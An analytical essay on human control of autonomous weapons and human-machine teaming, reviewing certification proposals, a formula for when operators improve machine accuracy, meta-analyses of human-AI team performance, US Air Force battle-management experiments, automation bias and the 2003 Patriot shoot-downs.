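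The pilot can't interact with the wingman after losing contact, so control has to come from the parameters and the environment. The pilot's orders could allow the wingman to attack only the chosen launcher, only within two minutes of losing contact, and only if its sensors detect no other vehicle nearby. Otherwise it would turn back. Cummings notes that the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses its link. People therefore choose whether an aircraft will continue an attack without contact when they design it or plan the mission.

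Hepworth and colleagues think cases like this show the limits of the idea of control. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits, and the machine decides how to carry it out, as a trusted subordinate would. In their fictional example, a robot vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey.

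This describes well how to give orders to a capable machine. But reporting back also requires a working link, so the commander still has to decide what the machine should do without one. Attacking is also harder to delegate than choosing a road, because a mistake can kill people who have nothing to do with the mission.

### Whether to keep a person in control of each attack

Heller sees problems like these as a reason to give up on controlling weapons in real time. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and stays calm, and that ICRAC's conditions assume an equally ideal operator. Real operators have the usual biases of people in combat and are also prone to automation bias. Warning them about the machine's mistakes can make them distrust it too much. Heller expects these problems to get worse, since more reliable machines make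 people more complacent and faster ones leave them less time.

Bo replies that "humans versus machines" is the wrong comparison, because many states treat human-machine teaming as the default way to use military AI. People choose and label the data that train the software, the software shapes what officers see, and the officers approve its proposals. An error can begin at any of these points and grow at the next. Bo adds that few statistics exist on how often people make targeting mistakes without AI, which makes it hard to show that a machine makes fewer.

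Schwarz and Renic object on moral grounds that programming a weapon in advance, without knowing exactly whom it will attack, is not the same as deciding in the moment to kill someone. They also accuse Heller of comparing real people with an ideal machine. One of Heller's accuracy figures, nearly 95%, came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls.

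In the 2025 reply, Heller accepted that company claims deserve suspicion, and stressed that an autonomous weapon should be used only where it can comply with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers. The state that wants to use it would have to show this. Heller also agreed that teaming needs examination, though some states would use autonomous weapons simply to replace soldiers. Heller considered it an empirical question whether targeting software helps or hampers an officer's judgment, and concluded that people should be out of the loop if we can trust the weapon, and in it otherwise.

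That rule seems too simple. A machine could make fewer mistakes than an officer overall and still make some that the officer would easily catch, such as mistaking a funeral procession for a military convoy. Keeping the officer would then save lives, as long as the officer had time to look and did not wrongly overrule the machine too often. Heller is right that this is an empirical question, but it concerns the officer and the machine together, which is close to Bo's point.

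Neither side thinks the officer who approves targets in seconds has much control. Heller would remove the officer once the machine is good enough, while Schwarz and Renic object to a system that demands such a pace. Better data on accuracy could narrow Heller's disagreement with Bo, but Schwarz and Renic's moral objection would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes.

### Certification and re-entry

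Heller's alternative to real-time control comes from Cummings, who proposed "meaningful human certification" in 2019. Before an attack, commanders would certify that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions, while engineers and the military would certify that the weapon can identify and engage such a target with better odds than a human. For moving or unexpected targets, Cummings wanted proof that the weapon was significantly better than people in similar circumstances, including at responding to surprises and following the rules of engagement. Cummings also wanted to end American weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

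Two accidents show what certification could and could not fix. In 1994 American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots were in direct control, and a weapon better at telling helicopters apart might have prevented the deaths. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates, and a certified weapon given those coordinates would have hit the embassy too.

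Cummings thought that machine vision was far too unreliable with moving targets to meet the requirement that it outperform people in similar circumstances, and that engineers did not know how to test it properly. That judgment was about the systems of 2019, so current ones need new tests, but the requirement still applies.

Certification keeps more human control than its name suggests, because people still decide the weapon's parameters and where it is used. It drops only the requirement that somebody control the weapon during the attack. Its main weakness is that a weapon's performance across many attacks doesn't show whether a particular attack is right, which can depend on last-minute changes such as someone walking into the street.

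Letting people re-enter the loop could help with such surprises. Jensen and Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, assume that states will eventually field fully autonomous weapons, and propose building in command pathways that let a person override them. Their example is a Soviet officer whose computers falsely reported incoming American missiles and rated the data as highly reliable. He did not pass the report on.

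Jensen and Sharp want armed forces to encourage people to overrule machines when the circumstances justify it, because people will tend to doubt themselves rather than the machine. They also argue that commanders can answer for a weapon only if they can at least turn it off. Someone who overrides a weapon without good reason and makes things worse should bear responsibility, while a justified override should carry no penalty, even if it turns out badly. This is fair in principle, but an officer who fears an investigation may decide it is safer not to intervene.

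Re-entry also requires a working link and a person who has followed events closely enough to know that something is wrong. It would therefore be much more useful for a drone that circles for an hour before attacking than for one already diving at its target.

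## Whether a team performs better than its members alone

The dispute between Heller and Bo depends partly on how well an officer and a machine perform together. Measuring that requires scores on the same task for the people alone, the machine alone and the team. Most experiments leave out at least one of these scores, and so do the US Air Force's published results.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is the result that an assessor compares the team's result with. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 70 of 100 missile launchers hidden in a set of satellite images, software working alone finds 90, and the analyst using the software finds 85. The team finds 15 more launchers than the analyst alone but five fewer than the software alone, so it is a success only if the analyst's result is the baseline.

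*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it "human augmentation" when a team outperforms its human members alone, and "human-AI synergy" when it outperforms both them and the machine alone. Synergy is the same as complementarity, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats as a yes-or-no property, so a team that found one more launcher than the software would be just as complementary as a team that found ten more. The team's answer doesn't have to match either member's first answer. If an analyst took a shape for a lorry and the software labelled it a launcher, the analyst might look again and decide that it is a decoy.

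The right baseline depends on what the armed force is trying to decide. If law or policy requires a person to approve every strike, the machine alone is not an option, and comparing the team with people alone shows whether the software is worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues accept human augmentation as a sensible measure in such cases. But testing the claim that keeping a person involved makes strikes more accurate requires comparing the team with the machine alone.

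Some teams have no machine-alone baseline. A drone wingman that needs a pilot to assign its tasks can't fly the mission alone, so an assessor might compare the pilot and drone with two crewed fighters, or with whatever else the same money would buy. The comparison is fair only if both options have the same time and information.

### When checking a machine helps

In the arrangement researchers have studied most, the machine proposes an answer and a person accepts or changes it. Three numbers determine the team's accuracy: the machine's own accuracy (*p*), the share of its errors that the person corrects (*c*), and the share of its right answers that the person overrides (*f*).

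The team ends up with the right answer in two situations. Either the machine is right and the person leaves its answer alone, which happens in *p*(1 − *f*) of cases, or the machine is wrong and the person corrects it, which happens in (1 − *p*)*c* of cases. So:

team accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Without the person, accuracy would be *p*. If the person corrects a fraction *c* of the machine's errors and changes a fraction *f* of its right answers to wrong ones, they add (1 − *p*)*c* to accuracy and subtract *pf*. The person therefore helps only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*.

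At a summit on military AI in Seoul, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that a machine with 95% reliability could be significantly less reliable in use than a 90% machine, if people struggle to fix the first machine's gaps and the second works better with its operator. They gave no figures for the operators, so the values of *c* and *f* below are invented. The table shows what happens to 2,000 proposals in each team.

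| | More accurate machine | Less accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine accuracy (*p*) | 95% | 90% |
| Share of errors corrected (*c*, invented) | 10% | 70% |
| Share of right answers overridden (*f*, invented) | 3% | 1% |
| Right answers before checking | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| Errors the person corrects | 10 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Right answers the person spoils | 57 | 18 |
| Right answers after checking | 1,853 | 1,922 |
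| Team accuracy | 92.65% | 96.1% |

The team with the less accurate machine performs better. This could happen if, for instance, that machine shows the image behind each proposal and marks the proposals it is unsure about, while the other machine supplies only a grid reference. The person checking the 95% accurate machine makes its results less accurate, so if accuracy were all that mattered, the military would do better to leave that machine unchecked.

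The condition can also be written as *c*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*). If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person's rate of correcting errors must be more than nine times their rate of spoiling right answers. The ratio must exceed 19 for a 95% machine and 99 for a 99% machine. Someone who wrongly overrides one in 100 right answers from a 99% machine would have to correct 99% of its errors to break even. A person who improves the results of one generation of software can therefore worsen those of a more accurate generation, even if both of their rates stay the same.

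Helmer and colleagues noted that many military systems assume a person will step in to fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check this assumption effectively. They added that planners often leave out the opposite effect, where a person overrules a correct machine. A test that measures only the algorithm's accuracy gives *p* but not the other two numbers.

The formula counts all errors as equally bad, though attacking an ambulance is far worse than missing a lorry. It also leaves out the time that checking takes and assumes that *c* and *f* are fixed, though people may well check less carefully as they see fewer mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a person can be worth including even when the machine is more accurate on average, if that person prevents rare but very harmful errors.

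### Outcomes, process and the state of the people

An assessor can measure many things besides accuracy. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) collects metrics from research on robots, drones and software assistants, and groups them by whether they describe the human, the machine or the team. Grouping metrics by whether they measure the outcome, the process or the people's condition is more useful for judging performance.

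Only outcome metrics, which measure what the team achieved, can show complementarity. Examples are how many targets the team identified correctly, how long a decision took and how many of its plans would have worked.

Process metrics describe how the team did the work. "Robot attention demand" is the fraction of task time an operator spends interacting with one machine, and "fan-out" is its inverse, the number of similar machines one person can handle at once. If each drone needs 12 minutes of attention an hour, its attention demand is 0.2 and the fan-out is five. That is close to the four or five systems that operators managed in the British trials of 2016. Five is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that the drones need attention one after another. "Neglect tolerance" is roughly how long a machine can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, though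 Damacharla and colleagues found that researchers interpret it in many ways.

Another process metric, intervention frequency, is easy to misread. In the invented example, the person changed the outcome of 67 proposals with the more accurate machine and 158 with the less accurate one. An assessor could not tell from those counts alone that most of the 67 changes were mistakes and most of the 158 were improvements. The assessor has to compare each intervention with the right answer, which also gives *c* and *f*.

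Researchers can assess operators' workload, stress, fatigue and situational awareness by tracking where they look, measuring stress hormones in their saliva or analysing their heartbeat. These measures can reveal problems that don't show up in the team's score. Two crews may both identify 90% of targets, but if one is already using all its attention, it will probably do worse when another drone arrives. But a low workload isn't a success by itself, since an operator may have stopped checking.

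In 2018, Damacharla and colleagues found no agreed benchmark metrics for human-machine teams, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues were still calling for standardised benchmarks. Two armed forces can therefore both report that a team "performed better" and mean different things.

### What experiments found up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they considered, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, each a measure of how much better or worse the team did than a baseline. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online for small tasks.

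The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the averages differ by five points.

On average, the teams did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two members alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So AI usually helped people, but the stronger member would usually have done better still working alone.

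Teams outperformed their stronger member by 0.46 when that member was the human, but fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the machine.

In one experiment, an AI with 73% accuracy advised people on two different tasks. People correctly identified 81% of bird images alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone, little better than chance, and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

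The formula gives a rough idea of how often people corrected the AI's errors or spoiled its right answers. In the bird task, the AI was wrong in 27 of every 100 cases and the team in only 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%. In the review task, they must have changed at least four of the AI's 73 right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, and only the people's ability to check it differed. An officer who can't read a radar signature unaided therefore probably can't be relied on to notice when software misreads one.

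The results also depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than their better member alone, with an effect size of 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did better by 0.19. The creation result rests on only 34 effect sizes, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. A staff officer may therefore be more likely to benefit from working with software when drafting plans than when approving or rejecting targets.

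Vaccaro and colleagues think the reason may be that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between their answers. Only three of the experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion.

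The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. The study could also include only tasks that people and AI can each do alone. This excludes some of the most interdependent teams, which is a limitation that matters for armed forces.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) read the same 74 papers more hopefully in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with feedback on results. Teams given both feedback and explanations of the AI's output tended to beat their better member, by about 0.3, while teams given only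 explanations did worse than their better member by about 0.31.

The evidence for the positive figure is thin. The figure comes from 24 effect sizes, its range of uncertainty includes zero, and no study varied feedback experimentally. But the idea fits military training fairly well, because a crew in an exercise can learn after every case whether it was right. It fits war much less well, because a crew may never learn who was in the vehicle it attacked. Berger and colleagues caution that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

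### Whether newer AI has changed the result

There were early signs that the shortfall might be disappearing. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction in its studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Most of the systems in that analysis also predated generative AI, which produces text and images and underlies today's planning agents.

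Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep updating the results. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better member alone, by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so it may not have grown. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to 0.20.

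Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that tested the AI alone as well as the human alone and the team. The rest, over 90%, can't show whether the team performed better than the AI alone. The experiments that tested all three may also differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

AI also helped people more when it was the stronger member. It clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two were about equal in creation tasks. Teams that divided the work, for instance by having each member handle different parts of a task, did better against both baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns are exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

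AI agents can also make mistakes when they collect evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different company recheck samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. A bigger concern is the age of the AI in the experiments. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of them probably tested models well behind those of late 2026. Stronger models would raise the machine-alone baseline that a team has to beat.

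Teams can still perform better than either member alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on ordering stock, in which a conventional algorithm made a recommendation, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. The full team scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of two shorter chains, one without the person and one without the language model. This gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The "human-only" chain also included the algorithm, so the experiment tests a person and a language model working together on top of older software.

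The stakes in medicine are closer to those in military work, but the evidence is less clear. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Doctors with a language model scored nearly five percentage points higher on a combined measure of diagnosis and treatment than doctors without one, but that figure comes from only two studies. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors using it did not always outperform it.

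The 2024 result has therefore held up on average. When a military team's machine is clearly better than its operators, it is sensible to assume, unless a test shows otherwise, that the operators do better with the machine than without it, but that the team is less accurate on average than the machine alone. This assumption is weaker for teams in which the operators and the machine divide the job, which researchers have tested much less.

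### The US Air Force's experiments

The most relevant military evidence comes from US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks building software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, combined several tools.

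Published results on human-machine teaming often compare software with people instead of testing teams of both. The table lists the figures the Air Force and its officers have made public.

| Event | People alone | Software alone | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | As a baseline | Valid solutions and errors | Decision time |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Time and number of options | Time, number of options and accuracy | No figures |
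| DASH 3, September 2025 | Time and validity of plans | Time and validity of plans | No figures |
| MASH, May 2026 | One officer's estimate of time | No figures | The same officer's estimate |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | No figures | No figures |

#### DASH 1 and DASH 2

DASH 1 had the clearest design. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), a public affairs article from one of the units involved, describes two phases. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with new software that recommended possible actions against a target or other object. With the software, the team took a seventh as long to make a decision, on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

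The decision time measures how crews performed with the software, though some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the crews had already been through one scenario. Having half of the crews start with the software would control for this. The other figures describe the software alone. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, said the software's errors were "on par with human error", but it is unclear whether crews using the software made more or fewer errors than the crews or the software alone.

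DASH 2 was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the software, but the accuracy figure, again "on par" with people, is for the software rather than for people using it.

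The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports different numbers from Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force. He said an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce 10 options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times as fast per option. The ratio of 10 options to three is far from the official factor of 30, perhaps because the figures describe different tools or different parts of the test.

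Claude added that not all of the options were viable. Some called for an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, which would hide the target from its sensor. Claude attributed this partly to the short preparation time, and expected that a person would need to check such plans for the foreseeable future. According to the Pentagon, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

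A test like this could easily show complementarity. People and software were about equally accurate and seem to have made different mistakes, since an experienced battle manager would probably notice the clouds. But nobody can check 6,000 solutions in an hour, since at three minutes each that would take 300 hours. So many options help a crew only if the software ranks them well enough that the crew can ignore nearly all of them.

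#### DASH 3

In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators and seven development teams worked on courses of action, such as how a bomber should approach a target and what refuelling and jamming it would need. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

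This compares the best of several tools with the people's overall result. A fairer comparison would put the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* includes further caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal classified networks and data.

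The software was new to these problems too, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. But the company behind the 97% score had prepared the briefing for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and converting the written passages. The "machine alone" score therefore depended on a lot of human work, which a unit in combat might not have time for.

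Limits in the simulation kept most weather out of the test, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The high score therefore doesn't show that the software had overcome the kind of error Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund said the team had seen no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

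Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for turning a problem into an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and errors were independent, about 67% of plans would have no errors. People could raise that figure by catching mistakes between steps, but DASH 3 did not test whether they would.

If the 97% score held up in normal work, a person who wrongly replaced 2% of the valid plans with bad ones would have to repair about 65% of the invalid ones just to break even. The formula may overstate the harm of wrongly rejecting plans, because rejecting a good plan does little damage if the software offers another good one. The measures that matter are whether the crew's final plan is valid and how long the crew took to submit it, but the published account reports neither. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the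 software's output "about 80% solutions" that gave people a foundation to build on. The people in the experiment were evidently changing the plans, which could have made them better or worse.

#### The 2026 events

MASH linked three tools in a chain. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second matched that action with a weapon or other capability, and the third built a course of action around the match. Companies had written the tools separately, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In such a chain, an error in the first tool can carry through to the last. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

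The Air Force has published no accuracy figures for the chain. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said that the crew could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task had taken a week earlier. That is a result for the team, but it is one officer's estimate after a week of practice and covers only speed. The laboratory's lead for the event said that the volume and quality of submitted plans rose sharply in the second week. By then, the developers had been changing the software in response to the crews' comments, so both the crews and the software were improving. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was still going on and described the faster decisions as an initial trend.

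The latest event took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, and the Air Force described it in September. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, researchers assessed runs with and without the companies' software in real time so that crews and developers could see what difference it made. The laboratory's lead said that a well-designed team can free up an operator's cognitive resources, which is a claim about workload, but the article has no figures for workload, speed or accuracy.

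The design of the July event could provide two of the three scores, people alone and people with software. The Air Force could get the third, software alone, by sending the software's top-ranked plan for each problem to the graders before anyone in the crew saw it. A two-week event can test only a few crews, and this would take none of their time. It would show how often people improved a plan and how often they made it worse, including on problems from their normal work, where they should do best.

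## Trust and reliance between operators and machines

A crew does better than its software alone only if it accepts the software's good proposals and rejects the bad ones. This depends on reliance, meaning what the operator does with the machine's output, though militaries usually discuss it in terms of trust, which is an attitude. An officer who distrusts a targeting program may still approve its proposals because there is no time to check them. A pilot may also watch an autopilot closely despite trusting it.

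### Four outcomes of a proposal

When a machine makes a proposal, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted (over-reliance) |
| The operator rejects | Wrongly rejected (under-reliance) | Rightly rejected |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite other evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish two resulting kinds of error: errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The table covers only errors of commission, since an operator can't accept or reject a warning that never came. Researchers often use the term "algorithm aversion" for the opposite tendency, rejecting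 output that deserved acceptance.

Accepting a wrong proposal does not by itself show that an operator is biased. If a program is right 95% of the time and the operator cannot check its proposals, accepting all of them may be the best policy, even though one in 20 will be wrong.

An average trust score can hide trust that is poorly calibrated to the machine's reliability. Suppose a program identifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and half the days are foggy. One crew expects those rates, while another expects 75% in all weather. Both crews report an average trust of 75%, but the second will probably accept too many of the program's identifications in fog and check too many in clear weather.

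### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a military task. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

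People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, in estimates that hold other characteristics constant. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

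The top of that curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale that runs to 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve also includes switches to both right and wrong answers, so it measures reliance, not over-reliance. There is some evidence that, among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background made better use of the AI's advice.

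In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed it in switching to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

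The two groups' average trust scores were almost identical, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, so the averages alone would not have shown the difference in behaviour. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to think it more accurate than people.

The cadets also responded more than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

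The result for under-reliance is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but they counted every trial in which the advice was correct and the participant did not change their answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include cadets whose first answer already matched the AI's. Those cadets agreed with the advice when they kept their answer, so the 45% probably overstates under-reliance by a lot.

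In both experiments, the advice on telling friend from enemy was right only about half the time. That is no better than chance, so participants would have lost nothing by ignoring it. They could not have known this, but it means the experiments are better evidence of how people react to an unfamiliar adviser than of how a crew adjusts to a machine it has used for months.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took part three years after the public did, by which time far more people had used AI tools. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice. The public got 52%, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

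### Why operators rely too much or too little

Time pressure and a heavy workload make it harder to check a machine's advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. An operator with several screens to watch is likely to drop the checks first, because skipping a check usually has no visible consequence.

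A long run without errors has a similar effect. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's driver-assistance system and became so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while dealing with emails and calls. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Some reduction in checking is sensible, since it would be wasteful to check a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases as closely as one that errs once in ten. Operators over-rely on a machine when they check less than its remaining errors justify, or don't start checking again when conditions change.

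Opaque output makes both kinds of mistake more likely, because an operator who can't see why a machine reached its answer has to accept or reject it on general impressions. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 studies on autonomous weapons and related systems, and lists opacity and misplaced trust among the main challenges. More than half of those studies were position papers, so the review is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how often these problems occur. Language models are opaque in a slightly different way, because a planning agent can give reasons for its plan, but those reasons can sound just as good when the plan is bad.

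A single memorable failure can lead people to under-rely on a system. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people trusted a system less after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable.

Stress can also make people disregard a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels and had received warnings of an attack when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

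Blame for this extends beyond the crew. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) studies the Vincennes as one of four cases and argues that earlier choices by procurement officials and contractors about software development were central to how the software contributed to the risk.

### The handover problem

Machines often return control to people in situations the machines cannot handle. The operator then gets the hardest cases, often with little warning and after a long time with little to do. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot shut itself off. The pilots' responses put the aircraft into a stall, a flood of alerts made it very hard for them to understand what was happening, and the aircraft crashed. Freedburg (2017) saw the same problem in accidents with Airbus jets, Tesla cars and Patriot missiles, whose operators could not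 switch fast enough from monitoring a computer to directing it.

An alarm can get an operator's attention in a second, but the operator still has to catch up on what they missed over the previous half hour before they can make a good decision. They may also be out of practice at doing the task by hand.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) works on a version of this problem in fighter aircraft. An AI flies the dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle, so the pilot has to divide attention between the battle and the AI. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes test pilots flying in L-29 jet trainers while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI. Unlike questionnaires, sensors can record changes in trust during a fight. But a pilot who rarely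 checks the AI may be complacent or may have judged it correctly, so researchers also need to know how well the AI was flying.

According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the programme seeks to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust. Calibrating trust and increasing it can conflict. If pilots already trust an AI too much, calibration means reducing their trust.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study partly funded by ACE, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an aid meant to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during real flight manoeuvres while an AI was supposedly flying the aircraft. With the aid, they performed better, had a lower workload and trusted the AI more. The better performance and lower workload are clear benefits. The rise in trust is a benefit only if the pilots had previously trusted the AI too little, and Smith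 and Schnell do not say in their summary whether they had.

ACE's AI has also flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, with safety pilots on board who could disengage it. Edwards Air Force Base reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence about the AI's flying, but they didn't test a handover. Safety pilots are there to watch the AI, whereas a pilot in combat would be busy with something else.

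### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. No single person or component caused either accident.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the system to reclassify it.

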